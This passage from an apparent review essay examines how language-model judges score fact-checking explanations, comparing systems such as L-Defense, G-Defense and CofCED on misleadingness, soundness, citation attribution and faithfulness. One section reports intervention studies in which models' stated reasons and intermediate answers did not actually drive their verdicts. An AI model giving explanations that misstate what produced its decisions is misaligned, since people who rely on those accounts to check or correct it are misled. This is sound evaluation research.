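On RAWFC, CofCED's verdicts are closer to the gold labels than ChatGPT-full's, with a discrepancy of 1.53 compared with 1.81, but the judge rated CofCED's explanations as more misleading, at 2.74 compared with 2.07. Wang and colleagues noticed this in both papers and attribute the high misleadingness score to incoherence, because sentences from different reports don't add up to an argument.

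This could mean that incoherent text misleads people, since a reader who can't follow an explanation may draw the wrong conclusion. But the judge could also have penalised clumsy writing under the wrong heading, since the definition of misleadingness doesn't mention coherence, which belongs to readability. Either interpretation would predict a higher misleadingness score where readability is lower, as happens on LIAR-RAW. CofCED's readability score is even lower there than on RAWFC (1.59, compared with 2.46), and its misleadingness score rises to 3.64, although its discrepancy is among the better ones.

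The ten volunteers who rated explanations for 30 RAWFC claims also found CofCED more misleading than ChatGPT-full, but by only 0.24 points, compared with the judge's 0.83 on the same claims. The volunteers rated CofCED less misleading than ChatGPT-claim, as the discrepancy scores would predict, while the judge rated it more misleading. So the volunteers' ratings seem to support some of the judge's penalty for CofCED, but most of that penalty probably comes from style. The volunteers may also have marked CofCED down for style.

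The scale makes this worse because it has no score for an explanation that supports no label. The sentences about the death toll and Obama's advice are neither consistent nor inconsistent with "half-true". A judge that must pick a number from 1 to 5 could reasonably give such an explanation a high score because it fails to support the right label, or a 3 because it doesn't support any label.

A better experiment would have a language model rewrite CofCED's sentences as connected prose without adding any facts. Readers would give their own verdict on each claim after reading one of the two versions. If the judge's score improved while readers' verdicts stayed the same, the judge must have been penalising style. Wang and colleagues already used a suitable procedure when they asked annotators to judge claims with and without explanations. The annotators made fewer errors with explanations from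 L-Defense or G-Defense, but CofCED's explanations weren't tested this way.

Asking the judge to justify its score is quicker but less reliable. Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek (2025), in *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, altered judges' explanations for their scores and checked how the scores changed. The explanations from several popular judges did not consistently match what drove the score. If a judge's explanation was that it had marked CofCED down for contradicting the label, that alone would be weak evidence that the contradiction had affected the score.

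Oracle's explanations are written to support the gold label, so they should all score 1 for misleadingness, but they average 1.52 on RAWFC and 1.85 on LIAR-RAW. The volunteers gave Oracle 1.47 on their 30 claims, so the judge alone doesn't explain the scores above 1. Oracle receives no news reports and may give poor or invented reasons for the right label. Labels such as "barely-true" are also hard to convey in prose, which could explain why the average is higher on LIAR-RAW.

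It therefore makes more sense to compare a system's score with Oracle's than with 1. On LIAR-RAW, G-Defense is only 0.17 points worse than Oracle, although it finds the correct label for about 32% of the claims in each class. Many of its wrong labels must be close to the correct ones, such as "false" instead of "barely-true", and these may not mislead readers much. But a reader who saw only the misleadingness score couldn't tell how often the system was wrong.

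### Does the evidence support the explanation?

Misleadingness doesn't penalise invented facts, so researchers need other measures for faithfulness to the evidence. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, check whether an explanation cites the right sources. Their method, citation masking and recovery, has four steps:

1. A language model receives a claim, its gold label and numbered passages of evidence, and writes an explanation that cites the passages by number.
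2. The researchers pick one passage and delete its number wherever the explanation cites it.
3. An annotator reads the passage and marks every sentence in the explanation that ought to cite it.
4. The researchers compare the marked sentences with those that originally cited the passage.

One of the claims is that Facebook will donate a dollar each time someone shares a photograph of a sick boy. Passage 9 says that Facebook doesn't make donations based on shares, and one sentence of the explanation cites it. Suppose an annotator marks that sentence and also a later one about how scammers benefit from such posts. Half of the marked sentences are right, so precision is 0.5. The annotator found the only sentence that cited the passage, so recall is 1. The F1 score combines the two:

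F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

A high F1 means a reader can tell from the content which passage each sentence relies on. A low one suggests that the citations are wrong or the sentences too vague, though the annotator may also have made a mistake.

Xing and colleagues tested this on 100 claims, with five crowd workers per claim. GPT-4's explanations had the highest F1, at 0.74 when GPT-4 had also chosen the passages and 0.63 when people had chosen them. LLaMA2's explanations scored 0.49 in both cases, partly because the model copied example citations from the prompt.

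The researchers then had models do the annotators' task. GPT-4 agreed most with the crowd workers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, and five other language models scored between 0.51 and 0.59. Two models trained to recognise entailment did much worse, at 0.29 and 0.34. They compare the passage with one sentence at a time, while the language models could read the whole explanation. A sentence such as "These posts are typically part of a scam" is hard to interpret without the one before it. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Xing and colleagues pooled all the crowd workers' answers for each claim and treated all wrong sentences as the same answer.

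Automating the method also changed one of the results. For GPT-4's explanations, the crowd workers' F1 was higher when GPT-4 had chosen the passages, but all six language models had a higher F1 when people had chosen them. Xing and colleagues conclude that evidence chosen by people leads to better explanations. They base this on tests of every cited passage, which only the models carried out. Those tests are more complete, but the conclusion is less secure because the models and the crowd workers disagreed where both did the task.

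The choice of annotator model matters even more when explanations are judged against a pass mark. With GPT-4 as annotator and passages chosen by people, 31% of GPT-4's explanations cited their sources accurately throughout, defined as an F1 of at least 0.6. For the same explanations, the figure was 66% with GPT-3.5 as annotator and 19% with Mistral, a smaller model.

Xing and colleagues stress that the method doesn't test whether the explanation is factually correct. Nor does it fully test whether the cited passages support the explanation. If the explanation had wrongly stated that Facebook *does* make donations based on shares, an annotator would still easily match that sentence to passage 9. The method also doesn't check sentences without citations, so it would miss an invented fact that had no citation.

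### Can automatic measures detect unsupported sentences?

Marinov tested four automatic measures that score support more directly, in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled 350 claims from PolitiFact and explained each label from the evidence. The four measures then scored the explanations:

- G-Eval, here with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, rates faithfulness to the evidence from 1 to 5. Marinov averaged two ratings because he couldn't obtain the probabilities.
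- UniEval uses a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is consistent with its source.
- FactCC classifies each sentence as faithful or unfaithful. Its model learned from sentences that researchers had deliberately corrupted, for example by negating them.
- QAGS turns each sentence into a question, answers it from the evidence and measures how similar the answer is to the sentence.

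Marinov added up to three sentences to the end of each explanation. True sentences unrelated to the claim lowered UniEval and FactCC scores by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered G-Eval scores less and barely changed QAGS scores. When the added sentences were on topic but unsupported by the evidence, the average scores on three of the four measures rose slightly, and the fourth dropped by no more than 0.08. Marinov concludes that none of the measures reliably detects invented content.

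Invented claims are dangerous when they are on topic. Readers are unlikely to mistake a sentence about another subject for an argument, but the made-up press office denial in the Supreme Court example would look like good evidence.

The four faithfulness measures were also nearly unrelated to one another. The strongest Spearman correlation between any two was −0.12. G-Eval also gave low scores to some explanations that closely followed the reasoning of PolitiFact's journalists but reached a wrong conclusion. Its scores seem to mix faithfulness to the evidence with faithfulness to the gold label.

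This study is small, and the weak judge explains part of the result. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares model judges with a human annotator on whether source documents support 492 summary sentences. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the annotator on up to 29% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, while the larger Qwen3-32B disagreed on 10% to 14%.

Model judges can agree quite closely with people when they are given the source and asked a narrow question. In *FACTUM* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B answered specific questions about whether a source supports a statement. Its average Cohen's kappa with people was 0.68, nearly as high as the 0.71 between two people. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between a model judge and a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal research reports.

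But high average agreement can hide failures on hard cases, because most citations in ordinary text are probably easy to check. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) focuses on hard citations from law, where the cited source is on the right topic but makes a different point. Leading models accepted 40% to 63% of these citations. Marinov found the same weakness with on-topic sentences, but here it can't be due to a small judge.

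Adding more judges may not help. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that judges disagree about whether a passage supports a claim because each has its own threshold for support. A majority vote averages these thresholds without showing what the right threshold is. The paper instead recommends checking the scores against examples with known answers. A majority vote did reduce errors in the forecasting experiment of Ashok and colleagues, but those judges had a reference answer, which left much less room for their thresholds to differ.

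### Did the stated reasons lead to the verdict?

No judge can tell from an explanation's text alone whether it is faithful to the process that produced the verdict. Suppose two systems write identical explanations for the Supreme Court claim, but one compared the reports and found no ruling, while the other reacted to Pelosi's name. Only one explanation is faithful, but a judge that reads only the text has to treat both the same.

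*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many plausible stories can account for any behaviour after the fact. A judge can find the most plausible story, but plausibility doesn't show that it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who argued that one has to test what would happen under different conditions.

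G-Defense predicts the overall verdict first, then has a language model mark each smaller claim as true or false, with that verdict in the prompt. The marks can't have contributed to the verdict, and the model may well have chosen them to fit it. Even so, the explanation can easily look like a record of how the system reached its verdict, and Wang and colleagues write that the graph of marked claims reflects the "internal reasoning process".

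*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simple intervention test, which adds one detail to the prompt and compares the model's decision and explanation with and without it. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if adding it changed the decision, and doesn't present it as a reason if the decision stayed the same. For the Supreme Court claim, one might add that a well-known senator had shared the story. If the verdict changed from "false" to "true" but the new explanation discussed only the news reports, that explanation would be unfaithful, however sound it seemed.

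In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) changed the model's own intermediate steps instead. Twelve models answered a few yes-or-no questions about each of 178 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, and then gave a verdict on the claim. A fixed rule determines which verdict follows from the answers. In the Supreme Court example, the questions might be whether the Court heard a case on impeachment and whether it ruled against Pelosi. If a model answered no to both and gave the verdict "refuted", the researchers would change the answers to yes and ask for the verdict again. A model that relies on its answers should change the verdict.

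Averaged over all twelve models in the paper's table, the verdict matched the model's own answers for 70% of the claims before any change, but for only 46% both before and after the change. The paper's text gives these averages as 72% and 49%, which fit the table only if one leaves out the largest model, Qwen3-235B. That model dropped from 45% to 10%, so its size did not prevent the drop.

Somov and colleagues suggest that the models could often infer the verdict directly. The models got 82% of the verdicts right on average without answering any questions first. If so, the questions and answers influenced the verdict but were not its basis, even though they would have looked like perfectly good reasoning to a judge.

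Somov and colleagues replaced correct answers with false ones and wrong answers with correct ones. Across their four datasets, models generally followed the corrections less often than the changes that introduced an error, though the two rates were closer to equal on AVeriTeC. This counts against the objection that a model that ignores a false replacement is being sensible rather than unfaithful, because sensible models would follow corrections more often. A stronger objection is that the models were all fairly small or ran without their built-in reasoning mode, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

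Intervention tests can give wrong results, for example if a model reacts to a change in wording rather than to the changed fact. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava evaluate such tests on tasks that include fact-checking. They edit a model internally to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and check whether a measure distinguishes the two.

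In experiments by Somov and colleagues, telling models more firmly to follow their intermediate answers helped only a little, but training them to do so helped substantially. The gap also largely disappeared when the model passed its answers to a separate program that worked out the verdict. A fact-checking system could be built the same way, with the answers that readers see as the only input to the verdict. Readers would then know that those answers decided the verdict, but not how the model arrived at them.

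## Does a high soundness score mean that the reasoning is right?

A high soundness score doesn't reliably mean that the reasoning is right. When L-Defense wrote explanations for the wrong verdict, ChatGPT gave them about 3.9 out of 5 for soundness, only 0.4 points less than explanations for the right one. Judges detect more flaws when the prompt contains the evidence or includes a question about what would happen if someone relied on the explanation. Even with good instructions, they miss errors that a careful person would catch.

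### Explanations written to order

Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT score both of L-Defense's explanations for every claim in the RAWFC test set. These are the average soundness scores:

| Gold label of the claim | Explanation for "false" | Explanation for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| False | 4.21 | 3.88 |
| Half-true | 4.09 | 4.10 |
| True | 3.92 | 4.45 |

Wang and colleagues read these scores as support for the assumption behind L-Defense. The scores do move in the right direction. As claims get truer, explanations for "true" score higher and explanations for "false" score lower, and the two are level for half-true claims.

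But the wrong-label explanations still average 3.88 and 3.92. They score 0.33 points lower than explanations for the right verdict if the claim is false, and 0.53 points lower if it is true. If the difference between the two scores varied from claim to claim with a standard deviation of one point, the explanation for the right verdict would score higher for about two claims in three, compared with one in two by chance.

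The scores are high partly because ChatGPT rates model-written text generously, but that alone doesn't explain why arguments for right and wrong answers score so similarly. Presentation seems to affect ChatGPT's scores far more than correctness does. CofCED's disconnected sentences averaged 1.93 for soundness on the same claims, about two points less than fluent arguments for the wrong answer. Some of that difference is fair, because sentences listed without connections hardly form an argument.

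In the G-Defense paper, Wang and colleagues describe soundness as reflecting "factual accuracy and logical coherence". An explanation with a false conclusion isn't factually accurate, so by this description it shouldn't score close to 4. One could still defend the judge by pointing to the definition, which requires only that an explanation *seem* valid and logical. An argument for a false conclusion can meet that standard, especially if the news reports are wrong.

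Wang and colleagues also expected many wrong-label explanations to be visibly bad. They wrote that the model would produce "inconsistent or untenable" reasons for a verdict if nothing in the reports supported it. The explanation for "true" in the Supreme Court example fits that description. Since the average score is 3.9, either such failures are rare or the judge often overlooks them, but the averages don't show which.

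### The same test with GPT-4

For G-Defense, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 as the judge and with different models and prompts for writing the explanations. Explanations for the right verdict again generally scored higher. For true claims, however, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's explanations for the verdict "false" an average soundness of 4.30. Explanations by the smaller model LLaMA3.1 for the same claims averaged 3.57 for "false" and 4.33 for "true".

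A wrong-label explanation by GPT-3.5 therefore scored about as well as a right-label one by LLaMA3.1. Which model wrote the explanation seems to have mattered nearly as much as whether the verdict was right, which is a problem when comparing systems built on different models. GPT-4 was a much stronger judge than the one used for L-Defense, but it still scored wrong-label explanations well above the bottom of the scale.

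Another experiment tested more directly whether a language model can tell which side has the better case. Wang and colleagues replaced the trained classifier in the LLaMA2 version of L-Defense with ChatGPT, which had to predict the verdict from the competing explanations. The share of correct verdicts, averaged over the three classes, fell from 60% to 39%, while guessing would give 33%. Wang and colleagues also ran this test with G-Defense, which gives the model competing explanations of several smaller claims. GPT-3.5 got 51% right, compared with 66% for the trained model.

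The explanations must contain useful clues, because the trained classifier scored 52% with the extracted sentences alone and did better with the explanations. It may have learned as much from phrases such as "no evidence" as from the quality of the arguments. Without that training, ChatGPT apparently couldn't make much use of the clues.

### Explanations that give only one of the reasons

It is hard to separate bad reasoning from bad evidence in explanations of news claims. Rule systems are easier to study because a program can work out exactly why they reached a decision. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had twenty language models explain why rule systems had denied a request. The study used seven systems, including the American rules for public housing, food assistance and student aid, and rules that control access to documents and software.

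In one case, a family applied for public housing. Its assets were over the limit, and it also owned a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a denial. The model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. This was all true, but the explanation left out the home, which would lead to another denial if the family reduced its assets and reapplied.

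Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. The test has three steps:

1. A program finds every reason for the denial. A reason is a smallest possible set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are.
2. A language model lists the facts that the explanation cites.
3. The program checks whether changing those facts, and nothing else, could get the request approved. The person must still be asking for the same thing, so a student who applies for a different grant hasn't solved the problem.

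An explanation passes exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If C is the set of changeable facts that it cites, the condition is

C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

In the housing case, the reasons are {assets} and {home}, while C is {assets}. C has nothing in common with {home}, so the explanation fails.

The program, or oracle, makes no errors about the rules, but step 2 relies on a language model. When Arunkumar V labelled the cited facts in 200 explanations by hand, the result was the same for 95% of them. That is accurate enough for testing a judge, though more than one human annotator would have been better.

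Three judges then rated 2,800 explanations each, all about denials from the part of the benchmark with several possible reasons. For each explanation, the judge answered a single prompt with three ratings from 1 to 5: whether the reasons are true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation is overall. The AUROC columns show how well each rating separated recourse-valid explanations from the others, where 0.5 is chance.

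| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Judge error alone doesn't explain the low figures for true reasons. The housing explanation gives a true reason, so a judge that rates it 5 is correct. But giving a true reason is a good guide to whether an explanation will help someone only when there is no other reason to mention. Even an exact check for a true reason, with no judge involved, had an AUROC of 0.49 for recourse on these denials. On denials with only one reason, where the check covered the smaller open models, the AUROC was 0.93.

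The judges also did badly on the question they actually answered, which was whether an explanation gave a true reason. Their ratings had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56 for identifying the explanations that did. Between 74% and 97% of explanations gave a true reason, depending on the model that wrote them, so an overall pass rate of 84% to 89% is plausible, but the judges were poor at telling which explanations should pass. Part of the mismatch may come from explanations that give one true reason and one false one. The exact check accepts these, while a judge could reasonably mark them down.

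### Why the question about the outcome worked

With GPT-6 Luna, changing the question raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.97 for the same explanations, probably because predicting the outcome takes more work than confirming that a reason is true. A judge can confirm a reason by matching the cited fact to a rule, but to predict the outcome it has to check the changed application against the remaining rules, and would then come across the family's home. This is an interpretation, since Arunkumar V didn't analyse how the judges arrived at their ratings.

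Rating soundness is closer to asking whether the reasons are true, because an explanation can seem valid and logical as long as nothing in it looks wrong. Asking what follows from the reasons might work better for fact-checking too. One could ask the judge to assume that the explanation describes the reports accurately, and then decide whether the opposite verdict is still possible. The explanation for "false" in the Supreme Court example would probably do worse on that question than on soundness, because it relies only on what the reports leave out. Nobody in these experiments tried this wording, and news reports don't determine a verdict as strictly as housing rules do.

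The outcome question also improved the overall quality rating that came after it, because the judge had just assessed whether the explanation would help. Arunkumar V had GPT-6 Luna rate 700 of the explanations again, with a separate call for each question. The AUROC for overall quality dropped from 0.94 in the joint prompt to 0.89, while the AUROC for the outcome rating hardly changed (0.96 to 0.97).

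Putting several criteria in one prompt can therefore improve a score as well as distort it. For fact-checking, it might help to ask a precise question about the reasoning just before asking for a soundness score, although the two answers would then not be independent evidence.

An AUROC of 0.89 for quality alone is still surprisingly high compared with 0.62 for true reasons. This may be because the judge gives thorough explanations higher scores. Among explanations of the same denial, counting the facts cited separates valid from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.87. The test favours long lists because an explanation that cites every changeable fact always passes. That doesn't carry over to fact-checking, where an explanation can cite ten facts and still omit the decisive one.

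Judges were very good at comparing whole systems. Average outcome ratings from GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B put the twenty models in almost the same order as the oracle, with Spearman correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. Leaving out each judge's ratings of its own explanations changed no AUROC by more than 0.005, so favouritism can't explain the results.

Even with that wording, the weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.67 on the outcome question. It also gave more explanations a 4 or 5 for having true reasons than any other judge did, so a user couldn't have told from its scores that it was a poor judge. Arunkumar V could tell only because the oracle had the right answers.

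### Marking students' mathematics

The housing explanations failed because of what they left out. In mathematics, a judge can also face steps that are plainly wrong. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real exams, 16 for each of 14 problems. Experts marked the answers step by step. Four language models then marked them using a reference solution and a detailed marking scheme, and had to analyse the student's steps before giving a score.

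To compare this with machine-written reasoning, the researchers also had language models of different strengths write 224 solutions in the role of a student, and experts marked them in the same way. The table shows how often each judge matched the expert's score exactly and how often it was at least two points off.

| Judge | Exact score, students | Exact score, models | Two or more points off, students | Two or more points off, models |
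|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A two-point error is serious under these marking schemes because it usually means that the judge gave credit for an important step that wasn't there, or missed one that was. People did much better. A second person marked 50 of the students' answers without seeing the first scores, gave the same score to 82% of them and was never two points off. With only 50 answers, the true rate of large disagreements could be as high as about 6%, but that is far below the rate for any of the judges.

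Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was at least two points off. The model tended to accept work that was roughly right. In 26 of the answers, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, often because the model gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, the student had left a logical gap, such as a missing condition, and the model was too lenient. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting that confused the model.

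That leniency matters for soundness because the typical flaw there is also a gap in the reasoning, as when L-Defense draws conclusions from what the reports don't mention. If a judge overlooks missing conditions in a proof even with a marking scheme that lists the required steps, there is little reason to trust it to notice them in a news explanation without one.

All four judges were more accurate on language models' solutions than on students' solutions. Mao and colleagues suggest that this is because models make more predictable errors. They measured how well a small language model could anticipate each next step by the highest probability it gave to any token in that step. This averaged about 0.33 for machine-written errors and 0.11 for the students' errors. Rewriting the surface style didn't close the gap in marking accuracy, so untidy wording probably isn't the only cause. Software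 transcribed the students' handwritten answers, so transcription errors that the researchers didn't correct may also have contributed.

Most automated fact-checking explanations come from language models, so the results for machine-written solutions are more relevant. Even in those results, the share of answers with a large error ranges from 13% to 43%. The results for students suggest caution in comparing systems with journalists. If judges are generally less accurate on human reasoning, they could misjudge a fact-checker's article more often than a chatbot's summary of it.

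### What the judge has to see

A judge can't detect some errors without seeing the evidence behind the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which someone asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found no fault with it in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

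The answer looked sensibly cautious, which makes it similar to the L-Defense explanations that say no sentence supports the claim. Whether such a statement is true depends on sentences the judge may not have seen.

The example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of language model answers based on retrieved passages, in which people marked the errors. The models made these errors on their own, so they are realistic, but some are probably much easier to spot than others. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On RAGTruth, the most capable judge had an F1 of 0.217 for finding errors without the passages, while a mid-range judge with the passages had 0.336. Both scores are low, as it is hard to locate the exact words that are wrong even with the passages.

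Deciding whether a statement has support is easier. On a second collection, LLM-AggreFact, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty statements that a judge flags and the share of good statements that it does not flag. Without the source, the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, not far above the chance level of 0.5. With the source, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795.

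If half of the statements are faulty, a judge with a score of 0.795 misjudges one statement in five. If its errors are independent, it would have about a one in four chance of judging every statement correctly in an explanation with six statements.

The judge doesn't need every document. In these experiments, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors when given only the 11% of the source closest to the statements. A RAWFC claim comes with 157 source sentences on average, so 11% would be about 17 sentences, slightly fewer than the 20 that L-Defense already selects. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

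The judge did worse still when Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with a plausible but unrelated text of the same length, and false alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. This can happen in fact-checking, where a search for a claim about a politician can easily return reports about another event. Numbering the sentences of the source and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 in that experiment.

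Even with evidence in the prompt, a judge can check only whether the explanation follows from the reports that the system found, not whether better reports exist. According to Wang and colleagues, most of L-Defense's errors happen because it extracts the wrong sentences. In the iPhone example, a judge given the same sentences might well find that none of them supported the claim and give a high soundness score, although the verdict was wrong.

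A judge without the necessary information can make a system worse if developers use its comments to revise the text. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a task where answers had to follow a list of constraints. The original answers met 84% of the constraints, but after revisions based on comments from a judge that hadn't seen the task, they met only 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any comments resulted in 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failures resulted in 90%. Comments from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the score nearly as much as comments from the judge that hadn't seen the task.

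These results deserve some caution. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions before their experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard the researchers had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. The benefit of showing the source is one of the clearer findings, but its size varies considerably between tasks.

### Would a gold label help?

A gold label is a very short reference answer, and it may not help a judge in the way the source does. Kumar and colleagues found that reference answers helped with questions that have a single correct answer but hurt with news summaries, which can be good in many different ways. Adding a correct reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, where precision is the share of flagged errors that were real. The reference summary alone was no better than giving the judge neither text,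 with a balanced accuracy of 0.552 compared with 0.565.

Like two summaries of the same text, two good explanations of the Supreme Court claim could use different facts, and a judge given the Snopes article might penalise the one that doesn't mention the blog post. The label "false" is less restrictive because it doesn't prescribe which facts to use. A judge given this label would see that the explanation for "true" has the wrong conclusion, and the gap between right-label and wrong-label explanations would almost certainly widen.

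But a wider gap wouldn't prove that the judge had become better at assessing reasoning, since the label could also lead it to give higher scores to bad arguments for the right verdict. Even a much fuller reference than a label can leave large errors. The judges that scored the students' mathematics had the complete solution and the marking scheme, and the best of them was still two or more points off for a quarter of the students.

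### Would a stronger judge help?

A stronger judge helps more on some questions than on others. In the study by Arunkumar V, the AUROC rose from 0.67 with the weakest judge to 0.97 with the strongest on the outcome question, but only from 0.56 to 0.62 on the question about true reasons. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, using a better judge couldn't make up for a missing source. The judges did slightly better than chance without the source because a capable model may already know some of the facts, but this advantage largely disappears for breaking news.

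A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it marks either. GPT-5.2 was two or more points off for 41% of the students' answers, compared with 26% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and Mao and colleagues note that being strong in mathematics doesn't guarantee that a model can judge unusual human errors well. All four of their judges reasoned before scoring, so asking for reasoning isn't enough to make the scores accurate. It may still have helped, but they didn't publish a comparison without it.

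The best evidence for reasoning comes from models that wrote explanations rather than judged them. When Arunkumar V let four open models reason at length before explaining a denial, the share of recourse-valid explanations rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. The task is similar to judging because the model has to search the rules for anything that would still block the request. But the share fell to 62–94% when there were four or more separate reasons to cover. A reasoning judge would probably have the same difficulty with a complicated claim, where a sound explanation has to address several points and a missing one is easy to overlook.

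## Do informativeness and readability scores reward substance or style?

Informativeness and readability scores probably reward both substance and style, but the published results don't make clear how much each contributes. Longer explanations didn't reliably score higher for informativeness in the L-Defense evaluation, so length alone doesn't explain the scores. But in a study of explanations for electricity forecasts, scores depended far more on which model wrote the explanation than on whether that model had information about what drove the forecast. Tests of what readers conclude from an explanation avoid some of these problems, although a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict can pass some of these tests.

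### Do longer explanations score higher?

Language-model judges have a reputation for preferring long answers, which researchers call verbosity bias. This bias could easily affect informativeness scores, because a longer text has more room for background. Wang and colleagues published the average length of each system's explanations in tokens, so readers can compare length with the judge's scores on the full test sets.

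| System | Tokens, RAWFC | Informativeness, RAWFC | Tokens, LIAR-RAW | Informativeness, LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 202 | 4.46 | 221 | 4.44 |
| CofCED | 298 | 2.89 | 221 | 1.75 |
| ChatGPT-full | 144 | 4.44 | 139 | 3.71 |
| ChatGPT-claim | 129 | 4.00 | 151 | 3.93 |
| L-Defense (ChatGPT) | 267 | 4.17 | 226 | 4.12 |
| L-Defense (LLaMA2) | 306 | 4.44 | 175 | 4.39 |

On RAWFC, CofCED's explanations are almost as long as those from the LLaMA2 version of L-Defense, but they score 1.55 points lower. ChatGPT-full gets the same score as the LLaMA2 version with fewer than half as many tokens.

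Comparing the two versions of L-Defense is fairer because they differ only in which model writes the explanations. The LLaMA2 version's explanations are 15% longer than the ChatGPT version's on RAWFC and 22% shorter on LIAR-RAW, but it scores 0.27 points higher on informativeness on both datasets.

Comparing each system's results across the two datasets leads to a similar conclusion. The LLaMA2 version's explanations are 43% shorter on LIAR-RAW than on RAWFC, but their score drops by only 0.05. ChatGPT-full's explanations hardly change in length, yet their score drops by 0.73. The datasets also contain different claims and reports, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but other differences must outweigh any effect it has.

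A moderate preference for length is still possible. Across all six systems, the Pearson correlation between length and informativeness is −0.36 on RAWFC and −0.21 on LIAR-RAW (calculated from the table). Without CofCED, the correlations rise to 0.31 and 0.70. With only five systems, even 0.70 could easily be due to chance.

L-Defense's average length is also partly due to its half-true verdicts, for which it gives the reader two explanations. If a third of its RAWFC verdicts were half-true, the ChatGPT version's individual explanations would average about 200 tokens, the same as Oracle's. The averages also can't show whether the judge preferred longer explanations *within* a system. To test that, one could lengthen each explanation only by restating its conclusion and see whether the score goes up.

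### Fluent writing or useful content?

If length doesn't explain CofCED's low scores, its disconnected and often ungrammatical sentences might. But those sentences also often fail to address the claim, while all the other systems write fluent prose that discusses it. Because no system has only one of these faults, the average scores can't separate the effect of poor writing from the effect of irrelevant content.

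The comparison with human ratings suggested that CofCED's form lowered its informativeness score. But other scores show that the judge also responds to content. These are its average informativeness scores for L-Defense's competing explanations of the RAWFC claims:

| Gold label of the claim | Explanation for "false" | Explanation for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| False | 4.06 | 3.95 |
| Half-true | 3.98 | 4.28 |
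| True | 3.85 | 4.46 |

Averaged over the three rows, explanations for "true" score 0.27 points higher than explanations for "false". The same model wrote both kinds, so fluency is unlikely to be the reason. A more likely reason is that many explanations for "false" do little more than state that none of the supplied sentences supports the claim, as in the Supreme Court and Kruger examples, whereas an explanation for "true" has to give some reason to believe the claim.

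That reason doesn't have to be good. For the claim about Apple and older iPhones, the explanation for "true" cites a study by a Harvard doctoral student, Harvard's reputation for rigour, a fall in iPhone shipments and the possible frustration of "gamers who do not use Apple products". All of this counts as new information, although the gamers have nothing to do with the claim. Unsurprisingly, then, explanations for the wrong verdict still average 3.95 for false claims and 3.85 for true ones.

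To separate the effects of fluency and content, one could write four versions of each explanation: fluent with the important facts, fluent without them, clumsy with them, and clumsy without them. If informativeness scores measured only content, fluent and clumsy versions with the same facts would score the same. Any difference would show how many points fluency adds.

### Which factors move the scores?

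Lukassen and colleagues varied the language model, forecasting method and prompt together in their study of 660 explanations. Three language models explained forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, made with four forecasting methods. Each model wrote explanations with up to eight kinds of prompt. Some prompts included attributions, which are numbers that show how much each input raised or lowered the forecast, and others left them out. The attributions came from either LIME or SHAP. SHAP divides the difference between a forecast and a baseline among the inputs. For example, last week's consumption might have added 12 kilowatt-hours to a baseline of 152.

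The prompts limited explanations to 200 words and six bullet points, partly to control verbosity bias. Two judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts, and helpfulness (whether a lay reader could tell how much to trust the forecast).

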